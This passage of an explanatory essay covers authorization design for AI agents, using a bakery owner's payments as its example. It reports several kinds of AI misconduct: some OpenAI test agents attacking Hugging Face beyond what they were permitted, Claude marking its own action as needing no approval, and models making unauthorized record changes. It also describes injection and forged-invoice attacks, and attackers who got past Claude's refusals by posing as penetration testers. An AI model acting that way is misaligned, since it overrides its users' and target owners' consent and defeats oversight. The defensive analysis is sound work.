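With the repair, no attack succeeded in the 40 sessions where the agent read the summary, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. In five or six of those sessions, the repaired policy would have allowed the attacker's action because the user hadn't specified a recipient, but the agent didn't complete it. One attack succeeded when the agent read only the user's messages, but it had also succeeded without compaction, so compaction didn't cause it.

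Moving the summary out of the user's place also stopped the attacks in these sessions, and it is much simpler. But the policy writer then no longer receives the user's earlier messages. In the rent test, a policy based only on "pay this month's rent" never restricted the recipient, because the account number was in one of those messages.

The researchers compared the gate with a filter modelled on OpenAI's approach, which keeps user messages apart from summaries but doesn't authenticate them. Within a single running program, the filter and the gate gave the policy writer the same text. When a record passed through a file that the agent could edit, the filter accepted repeated and altered messages that the gate rejected. The gate depends on keeping its secret keys out of the agent's reach, which takes extra care on a computer where the agent can run code.

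### A forged invoice through a trusted channel

Suppose an attacker breaks into Dunmore's mailbox and sends Ruth an invoice with the attacker's account number. Ruth tells the assistant to pay the account on Dunmore's latest invoice. Her message is authentic, and the gate passes it on unchanged. CaMeL can run a program that reads the invoice and pays that account, if the rules accept an account number from that source. AuthGraph confirms that the number came from the invoice, as Ruth wanted, so the assistant follows her instruction and pays the attacker.

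The labels can prevent this if the rules require the payee to come from Ruth's supplier list. The assistant then can't pay a new supplier, or an existing one that has changed banks, until Ruth updates the list. If she wants the assistant to take account numbers from invoices, the monitor needs evidence of who wrote each invoice, because tags on her own messages can't expose a forged one.

Dunmore could sign its invoices with a key kept outside its mailbox, and the monitor could label only correctly signed invoices as trusted. The monitor has to label each field according to who wrote it, not just the channel it arrived through. For instance, a bank's record of an incoming payment is good evidence of the amount, but the payer typed the reference, which could contain a hidden instruction even though it arrived through the bank's authenticated connection. Fei and colleagues therefore leave such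 fields untagged even when they come from a trusted tool.

Checking for Dunmore's signature would expose the forged invoice unless the attacker had obtained Dunmore's key. It would not catch a bill that Dunmore signed for a repair that never happened. To catch that, Ruth or someone who works for her has to know whether anyone came to fix the oven.

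## Whose permission counts: the user, the operator and the owner of the target

Ruth's permission matters most for a payment from the bakery's account. But if she tells her assistant to log in to a rival bakery's website and copy its customer list, the assistant is unauthorised because the list isn't hers to share, even though her instruction is clear and the record of it is genuine.

Up to three parties may have a say in an agent's action. The user gives the agent its task, the operator is the company that runs the agent and sets rules for its use, and the owner of the target controls the system on which the agent acts. Write P(p, x) for "principal p permits action x", and R(x) for the set of principals whose permission x requires. Then:

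*x is authorised if P(p, x) holds for every p in R(x).*

A good record may settle a dispute over whether a principal gave permission, but no record of the agent's behaviour can settle whether that principal's permission was needed.

### The tester and the intruder

A penetration tester is a security specialist whom an organisation hires to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. The tester and a criminal may examine the same server, find the same flaw and get in with the same free tool. The difference at that point is that the server's owner has consented to the tester's work. Even a volunteer who breaks in to help the owner is unauthorised without that consent.

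Testers therefore ask for a written agreement, called a scope, before they start. If Ruth hires someone to test the bakery's online shop, the scope might include:

- the systems to test, which are the shop's web address and the server behind it
- the dates, 12 to 16 October, and the hours, 8 p.m. to 6 a.m.
- the network address from which the tester will work
- forbidden actions, such as copying customers' records or taking the shop offline
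- an excluded system, the payment page, which another company runs
- the name of someone who can stop the test, and Ruth's signature.

Ordinary software can check much of this. If the tester uses an AI agent, a monitor can compare each target and time with the scope and refuse anything outside it. The signature can prove that Ruth approved the document, but not that she owns the server. She could show that she controls the web address by publishing a code there that the checker has chosen, as companies that issue website certificates often require. However, an intruder who had already taken over the site could publish the code too. If the shop rents its servers, their owner may also have separate rules about testing.

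Even honest parties can be wrong about whose permission they need. In September 2019, police in Iowa arrested two employees of the security company Coalfire who had entered the Dallas County courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them to test the building's security, and they carried a letter to prove it. But the building belonged to the county, which hadn't agreed to the test. Prosecutors dropped the charges a few months later.

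The owner of the target can check consent most easily, because it knows which tests it has agreed to, but the developer of the AI model may have only a user's claim or a pasted document about a system it has no connection with. Some companies avoid part of the problem by publishing a standing invitation to test certain systems under certain rules. The tester's identity then matters much less than whether each action follows the rules.

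### Spies who claimed to be testers

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude had been trained to refuse this kind of work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that the attackers got around this training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and persuading Claude that it was doing defensive testing.

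The attackers' software also broke the campaign into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the instances didn't receive the wider context. Most of the tools were free ones that penetration testers use.

The attackers were Claude's users, and they repeatedly gave it permission. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but people approved the move from exploring a network to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the choice of data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. A monitor that checked only for human approval of these steps would have found it. The approvals were invalid because the attackers had no authority over the targets.

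The claim to be a tester required no proof, and neither did the field "approved by the customer: yes" in Ruth's payment. A testing scope from one of the targets would have been better evidence, if someone had asked for it and checked it with the target. Anthropic eventually detected the attackers through their sustained activity, then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts and notifying victims. This account comes from Anthropic, which could see only how the group used Claude.

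### Verified users and unverified targets

AI developers have mostly responded by checking users, since they can rarely check targets. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, companies can apply for whole teams, and OpenAI's models then refuse fewer of their security requests. Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program in April for professionals doing legitimate work, such as penetration testing, that its safeguards might otherwise block.

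OpenAI applied a stricter version of this approach to GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI told Axios that it would limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers, and said in its launch announcement that it planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

Verification makes it harder to pose as a security professional. To pass, GTG-1002 would have needed convincing identities, a front company or somebody else's account. Verification also gives the developer a real person to hold responsible and makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name.

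Verification proves much less about a task. Suppose a verified tester has Ruth's permission to test the shop, but one evening the tester enters the address of Ruth's flour supplier instead, by mistake or out of curiosity. A check on the account gives the same result because the tester's identity and employer haven't changed. Her employer may not know about the second test, and the supplier hasn't agreed to it. Verification also doesn't show whether the person typing is the tester or someone who has stolen her login.

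A developer could also ask for evidence about each target, such as a signed scope and a code published on the site. This would suit tests of public websites but work less well inside a company's private network, where the developer can't look for the code. Users could still split an attack into jobs that don't mention a target. Other security work, such as reviewing one's own code, needs nobody else's consent.

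### An attack on Hugging Face that its owner had not permitted

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI both set the agents' task and ran them, so there was no outside user. It had authorised an evaluation of their hacking ability but not an attack on another company, and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

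The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and acted to contain them.

Hugging Face could tell that it hadn't authorised the agents without knowing who operated them. Identifying the operator still mattered because Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but only OpenAI could shut the agents down. Signed web requests, described earlier, could have identified the operator sooner, but an agent can break in without signing its requests.

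### Van Buren and the open gate

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and companies can sue.

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, could search a licence plate database from his patrol car. His department allowed this only for police work. In an FBI sting, an acquaintance paid him about $5,000 to look up a plate, and he did.

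In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Van Buren hadn't violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The majority held that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Van Buren was entitled to search for licence plates, so his reason for searching made no difference. The court called this test "gates-up-or-down", as Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* notes.

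The majority worried that, under the government's reading, employees who broke a rule about purpose by reading the news on a work computer could be committing a federal crime. The three dissenting judges thought the ordinary meaning of permission included its purpose. They compared Van Buren to a parking valet, who may drive a customer's car to park it but not to take it for a joyride.

The majority's test resembles a lookup in the access matrix. If Ruth's tester enters the excluded payment system, she exceeds her access. If she stays within the scope but sells her findings to a criminal, she doesn't exceed her access under this test, though she has broken her contract and very likely other laws. An employer or a permission system can still use declared purposes to decide what to allow.

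The court did not decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close a gate, or whether a contract or written policy can too. This matters for a website that bans AI agents in its terms of service, because the ban alone might not close the gate.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An earlier case had favoured website owners. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, Facebook sued Power Ventures, a company whose users had voluntarily shared their Facebook login details with it. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Facebook could revoke the company's access despite its users' permission, and that any access after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop was unauthorised.

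Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, raised the same question about an agent. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which includes an AI agent called the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how it shops:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find an item on Amazon.
2. The browser, running on the user's computer, fetches the page from Amazon.
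3. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers return instructions, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser.

Amazon's servers therefore communicate with the customer's browser and never directly with Perplexity.

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products couldn't use the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon sent a formal demand to stop in October and sued in November.

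The courts have since ruled several times:

| Date (2026) | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | District court | Ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued |
| 17 March | Ninth Circuit | Put that order on hold during the appeal |
| 4 August | Ninth Circuit | Cancelled the order |
| 10 September | Ninth Circuit | Left its August ruling in place after Amazon challenged it |
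| Reported 1 December | District court | Removed part of Amazon's amended lawsuit but let its claims about iPhones and iPads proceed |

Amazon argues that its customers can't give permission on its behalf. It wrote in its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), that Perplexity's trespass is no more lawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Amazon also argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's, because Perplexity's servers sent it instructions on where to go. In August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that owners need to be able to set the terms on which powerful and possibly destructive agents enter their systems (reported in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*).

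Perplexity replied that none of its computers had ever accessed Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in a customer's address, and argued that any intention to reach the checkout page was the customer's. It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs" (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). Civil-liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, filed briefs supporting Perplexity.

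The district judge accepted that customers had given the Assistant permission, but found that Amazon would probably win because Amazon itself had not, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). She considered it a close question.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed with her about who had accessed Amazon's computers. The court reasoned that the customer had done so, using the Assistant as a tool, because the CFAA applies to access by a person and Perplexity's servers hadn't contacted Amazon's computers. The judges added that ambiguities in a criminal law should be resolved in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's reading might make criminals of customers who used an agent.

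The Ninth Circuit kept its ruling narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The court didn't decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and in a footnote it preserved Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service.

The ruling depends heavily on where the software runs, so it leaves open the broader question of whether an agent needs the site's permission. If the browser had run on Perplexity's servers, the customer would still have given permission and Amazon would still have refused it, but Perplexity's computers would have contacted Amazon's. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers therefore advise developers to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents visit.

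That may explain why Amazon's claims about iPhones and iPads have survived. If the Assistant works differently on those devices, the reasoning from August may not cover them. Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing in November, the district judge suggested that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That claim avoids the problem of whether a tool can access a computer, because employees are people. The December decision let claims go forward without deciding who is right (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

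### Customers who agreed to the terms

Amazon's strongest remaining argument may be contractual. A customer can delegate only the rights she has, and she holds her account on Amazon's terms. If those terms exclude agents that don't identify themselves, she arguably has no right to send one. But she would then be the one breaking the contract. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's rules on agents address customers who use agents, not companies like Perplexity.

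Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, saw a problem with either outcome. Site owners need to be able to keep out hostile visitors, and Amazon had made its wishes clear. But if every site could make its preferences legally binding, people might have to check whether they were allowed to visit each one, and could break the law without realising it.

Owners can also block agents without going to court. On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from it. Amazon compares such agents to food delivery apps, which it argues should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to capture customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

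Amazon evidently found a way to recognise Muse, although an agent that uses a customer's login can look like the customer. Customers who sent Muse to its store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed".

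## Designing access control for an AI assistant

No single kind of evidence distinguishes all four origins of Ruth's payment, so a workable design has to combine several. The design below adds a broker, a small conventional program between the assistant and the bank. The broker holds the credentials, so the assistant can propose a payment but can't send one. Whenever Ruth gives the assistant work, she also picks a task template from a menu. Each template is a fixed list of permissions for a common job.

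### Seven steps from request to payment

Suppose Ruth picks "pay a supplier" and types "Pay this morning's invoice from Dunmore". The payment then has to get through these steps:

| Step | What happens | What the system stores | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The broker proves to the bank that it holds the key to which the bank tied its token. | The private key in the laptop's security chip, and the public key at the bank | The bank refuses the request and alerts Ruth. |
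| Grant | The bank issues a token for this task, good for one payment of up to £2,000 to a supplier on Ruth's list within an hour. | The limits, the expiry time and how much of the grant is left | The bank refuses. The assistant can ask Ruth for a new grant but can't widen this one. |
| Policy | A model that reads only Ruth's authenticated messages and her supplier list narrows the grant to Dunmore. | Her exact words with their tags, and the policy | If a tag is wrong, the assistant can't use any tools until Ruth sends a new request. |
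| Sources | The broker checks that the account number came from the supplier list and the amount from an invoice that Dunmore signed. | The source of each value | The broker saves the payment as a draft and shows Ruth which value failed. |
| Confirmation | The bank shows Ruth the exact payment in its own app on her phone. | Her answer, tied to that payment, with an expiry time | If she refuses or doesn't answer, the payment lapses. |
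| Execution | The bank checks the grant and the approval again as it moves the money. | The used approval, the amount spent and the invoice number | No money moves. If the bank's reply gets lost, the broker asks what happened before it tries again. |
| Record | The bank and the broker log the payment where the assistant can't edit the log. | Who acted for whom, the policy, the sources, the approval and the result | If the bank can't write its entry, it cancels the payment. |

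The broker runs under its own operating-system account and accepts proposals only from the assistant's account. The malicious program that came with the font runs under Ruth's account, so the broker ignores it. The program might still impersonate Ruth by typing an instruction into the assistant's chat window, which is one reason to put the confirmation on a different device.

The token has to carry the limits itself. Zhou and Zhang describe how restrictions can disappear between a policy and a credential. A user allows an assistant to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that says only "send mail". The mail service then checks the credential correctly and delivers a message to Bob. To prevent this, the system has to satisfy the condition:

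*effects that the credentials and checks allow ⊆ effects that the policy allows.*

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". If the bank's tokens could carry only the scope "payments", only the broker would enforce the limits, and anyone who got past the broker could pay anyone.

Lost replies also need more care with an AI agent. A conventional program that gets no answer sends the same request again with the same identifier, so the bank recognises the duplicate. An AI agent may instead change its plan, for example by splitting the amount in two, so the second attempt looks new to the bank. The broker therefore handles retries instead of the assistant, and the bank records the invoice number and counts the payment against the grant.

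### What still reaches Ruth's phone

| Origin | First step that separates it from the authorised agent | What can still reach the confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor | Identity. It can copy a token but not the key. | A program that takes over the broker, or types an instruction as Ruth |
| Hijacked agent | Grant. Ruth picked "summarise mail", which includes no payments. | A payment to Dunmore that she did ask for, with an amount that hidden text in the invoice has raised |
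| Overreaching agent | Grant. Ruth picked "list unpaid invoices", which includes no payments either. | A payment under "pay a supplier" when she wrote only "sort out Dunmore" and meant the assistant to query the bill |

Each case in the last column passes every step if Ruth approves it. So does Dunmore's signed bill for a repair that never happened.

If Ruth knowingly approves a payment she hadn't originally asked for, the assistant is no longer overreaching. Because her approval can authorise such a payment, the system has to ask for confirmation so that her answer reflects an actual decision.

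### Buttons that carry permission

Roesner, Kohno and colleagues addressed this problem for phones and browsers in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012). Some systems of the time asked for every permission when the user installed an app, before she could know how it would use them. Others interrupted her with prompts. A prompt asking whether the app could use the camera seemed pointless if she had just pressed "take photo", and such prompts taught people to ignore them.

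Their alternative is to treat what the user does anyway as the permission:

1. A trusted program that alone controls the camera supplies a camera button, called an access control gadget.
2. An app places the button on its own screen, but can't alter or cover it.
3. The operating system activates the button only after it has been fully visible in the same place for 200 milliseconds, so it can't appear under a finger that is already coming down.
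4. The user presses it, and the operating system makes sure that the press came from her and not from software.
5. The trusted program lets that app take a picture.

A fake button can't give access to the camera, because only the trusted program can grant it. In two studies, with 139 and 186 people, the approach matched users' expectations better than existing systems did. For example, people expected text on the clipboard to stay private until they pasted it.

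In Ruth's case, the bank's app supplies a button that reads "Pay Dunmore £1,840". The fourth step matters more now than in 2012 because some AI agents can operate a mouse and keyboard. An assistant that could press the button could approve its own payments.

The method works best when the user is there to press something. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, a later study, recommends separate authorisation for what apps do in the background. If Ruth wants the assistant to pay bills overnight, she has to set its limits beforehand. Roesner and colleagues also did not address whether the data is what the user thinks it is.

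### An approval for one exact payment

"Approve payment?" is a poor question because the answer could apply to any payment. The UT Austin lecture slides *Authorization you build* show how to tie an approval to one action. The system prepares the complete action and computes a hash of it. The approval stores this hash with the approver's identity, a 15-minute expiry time and a single-use number. Before acting, the system computes the hash again. If the assistant has changed the payee or the amount, the hashes differ and the approval is void.

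Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found 17 security advisories for three deployed agent products in which an approval didn't cover what the product did. In 12 of them, nothing had changed between the approval and the action. For example, one product displayed a command but hid some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, as when a user approved running a script and the product then ran a rewritten version. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is.

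An exact description is little use if the user can't tell what it means. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the permission prompt gave the user too little information. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" lets the script run whatever code it contains. Ruth's bank should therefore show the payee, the amount and the account the money will leave, rather than the assistant's tool call.

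The assistant must also be unable to approve its own actions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June. Although a permission in Anthropic's Claude chatbot was set to "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking and marked the call as requiring no approval. When they asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. The inference may have been right, but an approval that the agent can infer for itself provides no evidence, beyond the agent's own judgement, that the user authorised the action.

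### How people answer permission prompts

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided whether to approve each action. A second group saw only the actions a language model passed on to them. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

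| Design | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when prompted | Overreaching actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user decides every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| A model allows some and passes on the rest | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The rules did worst mainly because few of them allowed or denied an action outright. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved most of what the assistant asked for. In 56 cases, participants were asked during the day about an action to which they had earlier answered "never", and they approved it in 24 of those cases.

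The model flagged all seven overreaching actions and three legitimate ones. Refusing every flagged action would have stopped all the overreach but also blocked the three legitimate actions. However, this result comes from a single script, with one model decision per action.

Approving an overreaching action wasn't necessarily a mistake. The most popular was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which a participant might reasonably have wanted. Nobody's money was at stake. The approval rates aren't strictly comparable, because the third group saw prompts only for actions they had marked "ask". The difference in blocking between the rules and the model's review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

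Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described similar habits. One clicked through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes turned them off. Both results suggest asking Ruth to review only a few payments a week.

Another way to reduce prompts is to predict the user's answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations. Their system combines a language model, given a few of the user's past decisions, with a method that finds people who decided similarly. It correctly predicted 85.1% of all decisions and 94.4% of those it was confident about. Accuracy was 66.9% with no history for a user, and decisions from one to four earlier requests added 10.8%.

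These predictions concern data sharing, and an error rate of about one in seven would be far too high for payments. Prediction is also weak against false bills, which matter most here. Ruth has always paid Dunmore, so a system trained on her past choices would predict approval for a false bill as readily as for a real one. The assistant could reasonably use a prediction to decide when to ask her, or to fill in a draft, but it shouldn't treat the prediction as her consent.

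### Checking authority as the money moves

Suppose Ruth approves the payment at 9:00, has second thoughts about the bill, and withdraws her approval at 9:05. If the bank checked the approval at 9:00 and pays at 9:10, it pays against her wishes. Santos-Grueiro's remedy, which he first published in July 2026, is commit-time authorisation. The service that makes a change checks the authority for it in the same indivisible operation, so nothing can happen between the check and the change. For Ruth's payment, one approval record has to meet all of these conditions:

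- The approval is still in force.
- The facts it relied on are unchanged, so the invoice is still the version Ruth read.
- Any step that has to come first is complete.
- The payment matches the approved one exactly.
- Nobody has cancelled the task to which it belongs.

A single approval record must meet every condition. Suppose Ruth approves the first version of the invoice. Dunmore then sends a second version, which lists a different repair for the same amount. Ruth approves that one too, but then withdraws her second approval. The first approval is still in force, and the withdrawn one names the current invoice. A system that checks each condition separately would pay, even though no approval in force covers the current invoice.

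Santos-Grueiro tested five language models on 18 tasks that involved changing records. Their instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact on which it depended. With no protection in the service itself, the models made this many unauthorised changes in 36 runs each:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
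|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safeguards blocked some runs. Without a signal, the models could not discover some of the changes, so the first column doesn't measure carelessness. The last column is more informative because it shows how often the models used a status tool that let them check their authority. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, while Sonnet used it in only 12.

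The service allowed no unauthorised changes when it rechecked the authority itself. This was inevitable because the service and the scoring applied the same rule. The result shows that the check works as written, but someone still has to write a rule that includes every fact the owner cares about.

An agent can sometimes continue its task after a refusal. In a coding experiment, three of the models lost permission to publish to a live site without being told. After 11 of 12 refusals, they followed their instructions and published to a test site for which they had separate permission. The permission system used less than a millisecond more computing time on average than a simpler program enforcing the same rule. Blocked work was a bigger problem. When an approval was tied to the version of a whole record, the service refused harmless changes because somebody had edited a field that the agent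 never used.

Ruth's bank keeps both her approvals and her money, so it can check an approval and make the payment in one transaction. If another company kept the approvals, that company would have to issue a single-use reservation for the payment. If Ruth then withdrew her approval, the payment could still go through until the reservation expired, so the expiry time should be short.

### Limits that apply to every request

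Some protections work the same way wherever a request comes from, and narrow permissions are the most familiar of these. In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) built a system in which each permission covers one kind of action on one set of resources, such as reading calendar entries for October 2026. When an agent makes a call, the system lists the permissions the call needs and refuses it unless the agent's own permissions cover them all. An assistant asked to find time for a meeting can therefore be prevented from deleting other events to make room. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that the system only keeps an agent within its permissions and can't ensure that it takes the right action.

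Isolation limits which systems an assistant's mistakes can affect and where stolen data can be sent. Ruth's assistant might have access to only one folder, the mail server and the broker. Hidden text could still cause it to collect her customers' addresses, but the assistant couldn't upload them to a stranger's website. It might still email them, so the mail server needs its own rule restricting recipients.

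A spending limit caps how much the user can lose. If the assistant can pay at most £3,000 in any seven days and Ruth reads her statement every 14 days, no more than £6,000 can be misspent before she has a chance to notice. The bank has to apply the limit to the combined spending of all her agents. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that may buy one item and passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. To prevent this, a system has to check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in a single step. If the first purchase times out, the system has to keep the reservation until it can confirm whether that purchase went through.

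Delays give people time to catch an error. Yan suggests that reversible actions could go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels them. Ruth's bank could hold the assistant's payments until six in the evening, and hold a supplier's first payment for a day. A delay doesn't help if she never checks the payments, and it doesn't help with information, because nobody can take back a customer list once a stranger has read it. UT Austin's slides set stricter controls on actions that are harder to undo. Reading and local edits go ahead automatically, an email needs approval of its exact contents, and destroying data needs two people or an emergency procedure.

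### Smaller powers or better judgement

Designers of these systems disagree about how much to rely on fixed limits. The alternative is to give an agent broad access and have a model judge each action in context, as Claude Code's auto mode does.

In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal that the network company Cloudflare published in 2026, Silverlock argues for reducing what an agent can do so that there is less to judge, because an attacker can shape a model's judgement through the same text that misleads the agent. In Cloudflare's model, each task gets its own credential and a maximum set of permissions, which can shrink during the task but never grow. Before the agent receives sensitive data, a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet removes permissions the agent could use to leak it.

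His example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night:

1. The agent starts with permission to fetch the report, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a summary to the finance team.
2. It fetches the report. Before releasing the report to the agent, the system removes its access to the processor and to support cases.
3. The agent reads a ledger entry containing hidden text, which instructs it to attach the full account history to a support case.
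4. It tries to do so, and the system refuses because the permission is gone. The network also blocks a direct connection.
5. The agent can still post its summary, which has fixed fields for totals and no room for free text.

The system doesn't have to establish whether the agent was hijacked, so it would also refuse a support case that the finance team wanted. Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions will block harmless work along with attacks, and proposes using the refusals to improve the rules for later tasks. A person can't restore the lost permissions during the task and has to start a new task.

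Cloudflare sells network and computing services that could host such controls. The paper reports no measurements of how much work the controls block, and Silverlock doesn't claim to have solved the case of an agent that serves several people with different permissions.

Defenders of contextual judgement can argue that rigid systems stop agents from finishing legitimate tasks. CaMeL's fixed plans led it to finish about a third fewer AgentDojo tasks than an undefended agent, whereas auto mode blocked very few harmless actions but let through about one in six of the actions that went too far. The two tests used different tasks, so the results don't show which approach is better. AuthGraph also applies a strict check, but it finished nearly as many AgentDojo tasks as the undefended agent, so strict checks don't always block as much as CaMeL does.

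The two approaches can also work together. Silverlock describes Google's Beyond Zero model as using a reasoning engine for each access decision, and suggests that Cloudflare's limits could restrict what that engine has to judge. Michael and Roesner found that current commercial agents mostly gave users either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer over which they had little control. None of the 21 proposed systems they surveyed combined low user effort with formally defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

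For Ruth's payments, the limits should come first. She makes few payments, a refusal usually takes her a minute to deal with on her phone, and a wrong payment can cost up to £2,000. A model can still review each payment within those limits, provided it can only refuse the payment or pass it to her. Sorting her mail involves far more actions, and most mistakes are easy to undo, so a model's judgement can reasonably replace most of the prompts there.
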